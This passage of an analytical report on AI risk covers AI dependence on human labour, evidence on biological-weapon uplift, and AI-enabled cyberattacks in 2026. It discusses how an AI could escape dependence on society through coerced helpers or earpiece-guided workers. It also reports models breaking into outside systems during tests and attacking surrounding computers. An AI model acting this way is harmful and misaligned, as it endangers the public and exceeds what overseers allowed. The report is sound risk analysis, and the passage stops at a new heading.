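Because of this geography, the last 1% of the work would need more than 1% of the workers. At a mine with 500 workers, 1% of the work is five jobs. At a pumping station with two workers, it is a fiftieth of a job, but somebody still has to be within reach when a valve jams. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do these leftover tasks. She compares them to mental work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Their most important disagreement is probably whether physical work will follow that pattern,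 because an AI that could do 99% of every job would still depend on people everywhere.

### How many people an AI population needs

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee agreed that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thought millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do the work the robots couldn't, while Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

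Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people, but nobody has made a careful count. TSMC's chip factory in Arizona employs around 3,000 people, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026), and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce of a single data-centre site in Abilene, Texas, at over 5,000. Most of the tens of millions presumably work further back in the supply chain, in mining, electricity, transport and machine parts, or on the farms that feed everyone else. Together these people support a large AI population. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers, though they can't do everything that people can.

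An AI that needs tens of millions of people to keep running depends on something like the cooperation of a whole society, and it can hardly keep its plans secret. If it needs only thousands, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. If one in 100,000 of the world's almost six billion adults sided with an AI against everyone else, it would have nearly 60,000 helpers. That is a tiny fraction of the workforce it needs today, but many times more than a few thousand.

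The danger depends on how easily an AI could replace the people it needs as well as on how many it needs, so an AI that needs fewer people isn't always more dangerous. If the few thousand were irreplaceable specialists at known sites, governments could guard them or send them home, and a handful of refusals might stop a factory. The earpieces would remove that protection, because an AI that already had all the knowledge could replace anyone who refused with almost any healthy adult.

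### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch over the next two or three years:

- *How many humanoids factories make, and what they can do.* A rapid increase would move Lee towards Cotra's view even if the robots weren't very good. Of the humanoids installed in 2025, only a few thousand did real work, according to an industry estimate that Antena 3 passes on.
- *Cost.* This is falling fast. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan, as Hindustan Times reports.
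- *Hands.* Cotra wants to see a graph of their improvement, and to know whether poor hands are due to missing knowledge or just a lack of profit in making better ones.
- *Repair.* Lee wants evidence that robots can work for long periods and that fixing them is cheap.
- *General skill.* Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if robots stopped getting better at handling small changes in their surroundings.

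Cotra and Lee would interpret progress in specialised robots differently. Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production and track how many people each one needs, and she would count any kind of automation as progress. Lee would take a boom in specialised robots with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. Chip factories may soon provide a test. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that GlobalFoundries will start testing the humanoid Atlas on site in early 2027. At the company's Singapore plants, two four-legged robots have carried out more than 90,000 inspections since April, completing 99% of their missions. These robots find problems but don't fix them, so their success is consistent with both Lee's forecast and Cotra's.

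These observations would give little warning of the other route Cotra takes seriously, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can put the probability of this route very low. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that even a superintelligence would have to wait for slow experiments, and thinks developing such machines might take decades.

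## Biological weapons: what AI adds to an attacker's ability

AI still needs people to do physical work, but a person with bad intentions can do that work. Researchers have studied this combination closely for biological weapons because a disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker could reach directly.

*Uplift* is the increase in what a person can achieve with AI over what the same person could achieve without it. Nobody can learn the same task for the first time twice, so researchers usually split people at random into two groups, give AI to one, and let both use the internet. The result depends heavily on what they then measure:

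- *Test scores*: how well people answer written questions, or how good their plans look to expert judges.
- *Laboratory performance*: whether people can make real experiments work.
- *The chance of a real attack*, which also depends on how many people would try, what they could obtain and who might stop them. Nobody can measure this directly, since no AI-enabled attack has happened, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out.

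In 2025, the best AI models outscored nearly all the expert virologists on one written test. But beginners who did laboratory work with the help of such models were no more likely to complete it than beginners who used a search engine.

### What experts expected from a test score

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a written test of 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Leading human experts average about 22%. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five expert teams on the test.

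The study also gives a figure of 0.4% with safeguards, but for a different scenario from the 1.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast is 1.25% if AI enables half of all non-experts to make a particular live virus. It falls to 0.4% if developers keep their leading models private and prevent users from getting round the safeguards, and if major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, the medians imply that these measures remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

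The second scenario's lower figure is strange. If half of all untrained people could make a virus, that should be much more alarming than a high score on a troubleshooting test. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of much broader abilities, or differences of this size may just be noise.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. Read literally, the experts' forecast then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%. These were different people, and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the answer slightly. AI companies had also added safeguards since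 the first survey, which may have lowered it. Still, the later survey didn't show the fivefold rise that experts had predicted, even though the condition for it had been met.

The later group also disagreed widely, though all of its members could look up the same test results. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

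### Trials with written answers

The report on the first well-known exercise, in 2023, concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but the exercise did not compare chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Later researchers added that comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed their results and found no study in which AI added a statistically significant risk beyond internet access.

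More recent trials have found clear effects. The think tank RAND and two AI companies tested how well people planned dangerous biological work or answered questions about it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems. In every trial in the table, the comparison group had internet access but no AI.

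| Trial | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Plans not significantly better |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10; not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | PhD-level experts | 1.97 times the score on a written virology task |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Average score 0.64 against 0.37; significant |
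| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 beginners | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

Anthropic was testing its own product, but any temptation to play down the danger can't explain why it found so much uplift. The more serious weakness is that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a workable plan. Anthropic's judges didn't consider even the best plans in the 2026 trial fully viable.

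Beginners using AI also scored lower on the virology test than recent models did alone, 28% compared with 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Part of the gap may come from the use of different models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that beginners did worse with AI than the AI did by itself. Beginners may reject a correct answer or ask the wrong question because they don't know the subject.

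### The wet-laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of practical skill, which was run for the non-profit Active Site. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus, with a list of objectives but no instructions. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

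Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall results as a positive but statistically insignificant trend.

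Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a somewhat more precise estimate, which was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. On the task where AI helped most, 69% of people succeeded with it and 55% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The pooled analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

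The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had only eight weeks, while a determined person might spend a year on a real attempt. They also couldn't study at home and had received only four hours of training in using AI.

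The result surprised most of the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey. The median forecast was that 12% would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

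The change is small given how far the result was from what they expected. This makes sense if most of their 0.3% estimate did not depend on beginners using chatbots. Their definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, and trained people could also carry out an attack.

### What the models got wrong, and what has changed

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and showed how much this mattered. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 participants in the AI group with choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use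 an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

So the success rate at the practical part could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than the 12 in 56, or 21%, implied by the original count. If all 60 people who reached this point had received correct advice and succeeded at the 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. It also covers only one task, and the people without AI presumably made bad choices too. Still, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures that had looked like poor manual skill.

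This matters for newer models because developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Ben Mueller's post about SecureBio's work, describes newer tests in which AI agents complete technical tasks instead of answering questions. The agents matched or beat PhD biologists, who averaged 24%. In one check, a laboratory robot successfully carried out an AI-written procedure.

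The best evidence on current models would come from repeating the trial. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These figures look low, given how badly forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on tests and what the reanalysis found.

METR (2026), in a post by one of the Active Site trial's authors, proposes running such trials about every six months. The trial's $1.9 million cost is affordable, but it took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was under way. The post also calls for trials with expert teams, which are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define. Testing experts is important because they gained more than students in OpenAI's trial and are already closer to being able to make a biological weapon.

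### Whether practical skill still protects

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Many biologists regard the need for it as the main reason published instructions haven't led to more attacks. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing many times under supervision. Students may need more than 50 attempts to master even a basic skill.

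Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that much of this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so no individual could pass it on. A Soviet factory needed five years to produce a weapon designed at an institute, even though it received detailed instructions and samples. Scientists from the institute had to come and work alongside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three of the five years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong, a problem many people in the Active Site trial had.

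Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND take the opposite view in a 2025 paper that *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that AI could put much of the necessary guidance into words. Their main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. He had to solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions, and Brent and McKelvey think his work was more complicated than much laboratory work with viruses.

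A single success shows that something is possible, but not how often people fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to work on biological weapons, but its biological attacks killed nobody.

Donoughe, who led SecureBio's work on AI, says the group's research so far suggests that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. The Active Site trial partly supports this. The organisers expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without a mentor or AI. Participants with and without AI also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of these skills are hard to describe in writing but don't require years of apprenticeship.

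On balance, the evidence has weakened the claim that individual tasks are beyond an untrained person more than it has weakened the claim about whole programmes. Only about one beginner in fifteen finished three tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, and making a weapon would take much more. However, the Soviet factory staff couldn't consult an expert at any hour, so their five years may not be a good guide to how long people with much better AI would need. Repeating the trial with newer models could help settle the dispute. If the models gave correct advice throughout and beginners still failed at the same rate, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's side would have a much stronger case.

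Robots could make a beginner's manual skill matter less by doing the laboratory work. An attacker would then need access to an automated laboratory, whose owner could check customers' identities and requests.

### From uplift to the chance of an attack

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that help with a few steps makes little difference when many must succeed. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.8%. But improvements to individual steps also multiply. If AI made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which is the trial's pooled estimate for a typical task, each chance would rise to 70% and the overall chance to 8%, about ten times as high. If it improved only two of the seven, the overall chance would be 1.5%. So a modest average uplift could be close to harmless or very serious, depending on how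 many steps it applies to.

The number of people who would try matters just as much. In an invented example, everyone agrees that AI raises a beginner's chance of acquiring the necessary skill from 1% to 5%, and that someone with the skill has a 1% chance of overcoming every other obstacle and causing an epidemic.

| People who try each year | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Increase |
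|---|---|---|---|
| 10 beginners | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times |
| 100 beginners | 1% | 5% | 5 times |
| 9 beginners and 1 expert with a 50% chance of having the skill | 0.59% | 0.95% | 1.6 times |
| 10 beginners without AI, 30 with it | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |

The same measured uplift gives a final risk of between 0.5% and 5%. The uplift matters less in the third row because the expert already accounts for most of the risk. In the last row, AI attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. The share of attackers who now fail for lack of skill also limits how much AI can add. If 99% fail for that reason, perfect AI help could multiply the risk a hundredfold, but if only half do, it could at most double the risk.

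Little evidence exists about how many people would attempt a biological attack. Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, worries that many malicious but otherwise average people might use an easy way to kill millions if they had one. The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* think few would, because an attacker can't aim a disease or control when it spreads. Bombs and cyberattacks suit most purposes better, and AI makes those easier too. This is a good reason to expect few attempts by groups with political goals, but it applies less to someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible.

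GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts the whole calculation using historical cases and expert judgement. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make certain pathogens, and also clearly helped people plan an attack, the report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but all with wide uncertainty. In the Active Site trial, people with AI were no more likely to finish all the core tasks, although their success rate on one of them was about 14 percentage points higher. That trial used different tasks from those in GovAI's scenario, and its models are now old.

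Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a weaker link between skill and risk. If a future trial found that 25% of people completed the core tasks with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The proportional increase in deliberate outbreaks may be larger, because the total also includes accidents. If accidents made up half of the 0.3% and AI didn't change their risk, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly fourfold.

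Governments can reduce the risk without knowing which row of the table is right. Halving the 1% chance of getting past the other obstacles would halve the risk in every row. Screening DNA orders is meant to lower that chance. The United States has recently imposed new rules on these orders, according to a report in Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

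Safeguards inside the models are harder to rely on, because people can download some models and remove the safeguards. METR's proposal to test every six months assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a danger. A company can do that for a model it runs on its own computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

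## Cyberattacks: a capability threshold already crossed

Attackers are already using downloaded AI models to break into computer networks. Forecasts of biological harm rest on trials and judgement, because nobody has caused an epidemic with AI's help. In computer security, AI has reached the capability level that people had made predictions about, and governments have started to count the results.

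### What people feared

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, made one of the more cautious predictions in May 2025. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the agency expected AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack.

Predictions became more alarming on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes opinions ranging from the view that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars to the view that small, freely available models could do similar things. Richard Horne,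 head of the NCSC, thought such models were exposing more weaknesses but "not finding new attacks", as Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* reports that Dario Amodei warned later in the year that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, a period that hasn't ended yet.

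The most severe of these predictions make the most sense for a model that anyone can use without safeguards. No company has released Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra that way, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is only weak evidence against those predictions.

### Breaking into a network unaided

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of them, The Last Ones, and that a later version also finished a simulation of industrial controls. In December 2026, AISI published results for a much harder network, Zero Energy.

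| Simulated network | Difficulty | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, weak defences, a planted route to the goal | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial controls, no active defenders | Later version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong security controls, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

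AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had to gain administrator control of a fictional company's research network without hints. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%.

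Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security staff or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start, though they had no login details.
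- One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. That makes it unlike most companies' networks, but not necessarily easier to attack. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks it may be more secure than many of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also says the test doesn't show that a model could evade a good security team.

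AISI's findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyber capability, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports. A model meets that threshold if it can carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal, or if it can exploit unknown flaws. Zero Energy is good evidence that these models can do the first, though it is a single network. For the second, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

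But "hardened" systems vary widely in how well they are protected. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded at 39% of challenges rated hard and none rated elite. A model that meets the threshold may still be unable to breach the best-protected systems.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It treats finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, as separate skills.

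The jump in exploit writing was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The sceptics who had called the two models about equal were relying on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

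The gain in discovery was less clear. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the widely used code of the curl project, which volunteers and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. The project's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools.

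Epoch AI concluded in a review that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier AI was already very good at it. Its practical advantage over earlier AI was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That can still matter a lot, because staff have to check every report. The review predates GPT-6 Astra, which found two previously unknown flaws while OpenAI was testing it on known ones.

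### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen noticeably since September, and that attackers had broken into some organisations' systems and disrupted their work. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the attackers used automated tools that security staff normally use to test their own defences. They ran these tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. They got in through old weaknesses such as poor passwords and exposed services, but the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed.

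The NCSC's cautious 2025 prediction has been fairly accurate so far. The attacks also required much less capability than the Critical threshold describes. Guessing a weak password, for example, doesn't require finding unknown flaws in hardened systems. Much of the harm in 2026 seems to have come from models making ordinary hacking skills easier to obtain.

In the United States, the FBI warned in November that criminals had been using one such tool since at least August, and that some intruders had gained privileged access within three hours. One campaign stole the data of about 67,000 people in South Korea. In another, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations, though IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* describes these as attempts, not confirmed breaches. On 5 December the FBI issued another warning, about campaigns since at least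 October against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. That warning followed break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department, according to Shuvrajit's *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

Some intrusions had no human attacker. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that, during tests, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic's models broke into other outside systems. OpenAI then tested whether its models would attack the surrounding computers instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But AISI found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unauthorised attack more often than earlier OpenAI models, so better behaviour in one test may not carry over to another.

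### More attacks and more damage

Japan has published the most dramatic numbers. Companies there reported 2,094 data breaches from unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com. They reported 830 of these in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, which is seven or eight times the average for the previous six months.

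A research company's separate count of leaks from cyberattacks rose much less. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* gives 454 leaks for January to September, up 49% on the year before, and 31 more by 13 October, about 1.4 times the earlier daily rate. Delays in publicising incidents might explain part of the gap, as might single attacks that produce many reports. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes an attack on one cloud provider in early October that disabled services for 495 clients. If half of those clients had filed a report, that attack would account for about 30% of the official October figure.

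Damage is also concentrated in a few incidents. Four of the 830 October breaches affected more than 10 million people each, while 588 affected fewer than 100,000. In Britain, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 (4%) as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A large rise in minor attacks might therefore do less harm than a single additional serious attack.

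Attacks were rising quickly before attackers had much help from AI. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36% a year. It had counted about 7,500 by the end of September 2026. At that pace the year's total would be about 10,000, up 41% from 2025. That is close to the earlier growth rate, so AI's effect on this kind of crime is hard to see. None of the incidents the company's team analysed was a fully automated AI attack, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*. The autumn surge may change the full-year result.

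Figures for money lost take longer to appear. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from online crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast how this total would grow. The last row below shows the total if losses kept growing at their 2022 to 2025 rate, about 27% a year.

| Reported US losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
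| Median forecast, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median forecast, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth continues at the 2022–25 rate | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

The Forecasting Research Institute emphasises that the 2031 forecast is 52% higher with rapid progress. More surprisingly, even with rapid progress the median expert expected losses to grow by about 22% a year, more slowly than they had already been growing. But the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more in that scenario. They answered in May and June, before the autumn attacks. The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first check on their forecasts.

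That total will be a poor measure of what models like GPT-6 Astra can do to networks. It covers all online crime, and the experts expected much of the increase to come from deception that doesn't require breaking into anything, such as faked voices and personalised messages. It also covers only losses reported to the FBI, so it could miss most of the cost of a closed hospital or an empty supermarket. The same panel thought rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe about five times as likely, a far larger effect than the 52% for crime losses.

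### One flaw that both sides can find

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a capability available to both sides helps attackers or defenders more. In 2026, researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. Any of them could have helped attackers or defenders, depending on who found it first and what happened next.

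Suppose attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*. If defenders have the new AI for *h* years before attackers do, and attackers can't find the flaw without it, the chance that attackers find it first is

*e*^(−*dh*) × *a*/(*a* + *d*).

The attackers' chance of finding a flaw first is the chance that it goes undiscovered during the defenders' head start, multiplied by the attackers' chance of finding it first after that. With no head start and an invented rate of two finds a year for each side, attackers find it first half the time. A five-month head start cuts this to 22%, and if defenders also search three times as hard, it falls to 2%. AI that made both sides ten times faster, with no head start, would leave the chance at half, but the flaws would be found within weeks and overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

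Finding the flaw first protects nobody until users install the fix. Publishing a fix also reveals that the flaw exists, so attackers can try to write an exploit before users install it. In a hypothetical case, 40% of organisations install the fix within a day, 50% take a month and 10% never do. If attackers need two months to write an exploit, only the last 10% are still vulnerable. If AI lets them do it in two days, 60% are. Epoch AI's finding about exploit writing is therefore worrying for slow organisations, even though the gain in finding flaws was unclear. If the middle group also installed the fix within a day, the vulnerable share would fall back to 10%. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

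Speed doesn't help with the remaining 10%. Some old equipment can't accept updates, and its maker may no longer exist. The NCSC recommends taking such systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them. That is sensible advice for an old file server, but much harder to follow for a machine that a factory or hospital depends on.

Updating in a hurry is also risky. Adevărul reports that American officials have linked rushed software updates to recent outages that affected Microsoft services, US air traffic and an internal network at the National Security Agency. Whether it is reasonable or reckless for an organisation to delay an update for a week of testing may depend on how fast attackers act.

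### Head starts and resilience

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered Mythos Preview first to companies such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase so that they could fix flaws before anyone else learned of them. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced security features to a small group of testers at first. British government pilots have used leading models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in public systems.

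This kind of head start is short. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent downloadable models performed about as well at cyber tasks as leading models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this result didn't show whether later downloadable models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh expects downloadable models comparable to Astra during 2027. Early access also helps companies that write software most. A small water company relies on its supplier to fix flaws in the supplier's code, and only the water company can change its default passwords.

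Kapoor and Narayanan therefore favour *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand attacks whoever has the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model often can't detect harmful requests, because the same email could be marketing or fraud, so much of the protection has to come from email filters, browsers and well-run networks. They also point out that earlier automated tools for finding software flaws helped defenders, who could use them before attackers did. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful models to a few companies, because others will eventually catch up and everyone would meanwhile depend on those companies.

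The autumn attacks support much of this argument. The attackers used models that nobody can withdraw from circulation, so limiting access to Mythos or Astra could not have stopped them. They exploited weaknesses that ordinary good security practice would have removed.

People have known for years how to defend against cyberattacks, but often don't do it. Haigh admits that none of the NCSC's advice is new. Hammer notes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that more than 70% of the American water systems inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 were breaking basic security rules. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, says that defenders can win but won't. Companies also don't bear all the losses from their own weak security. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost it more than $260 million directly and hurt its suppliers too, according to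 Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

Another objection is that an intrusion can finish before people respond. One that takes three hours on a Sunday is over before a security team meets on Monday. The NCSC wants AI agents to help defend networks in real time. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, that a mistaken defensive action in a hospital or an industrial plant can be as disruptive as an attack.

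Early access and resilience work better together than either does alone. A few months' lead over attackers helps only if organisations use it to install fixes and disconnect old equipment, and they are more likely to manage that with months instead of days.

### From a break-in to a blackout

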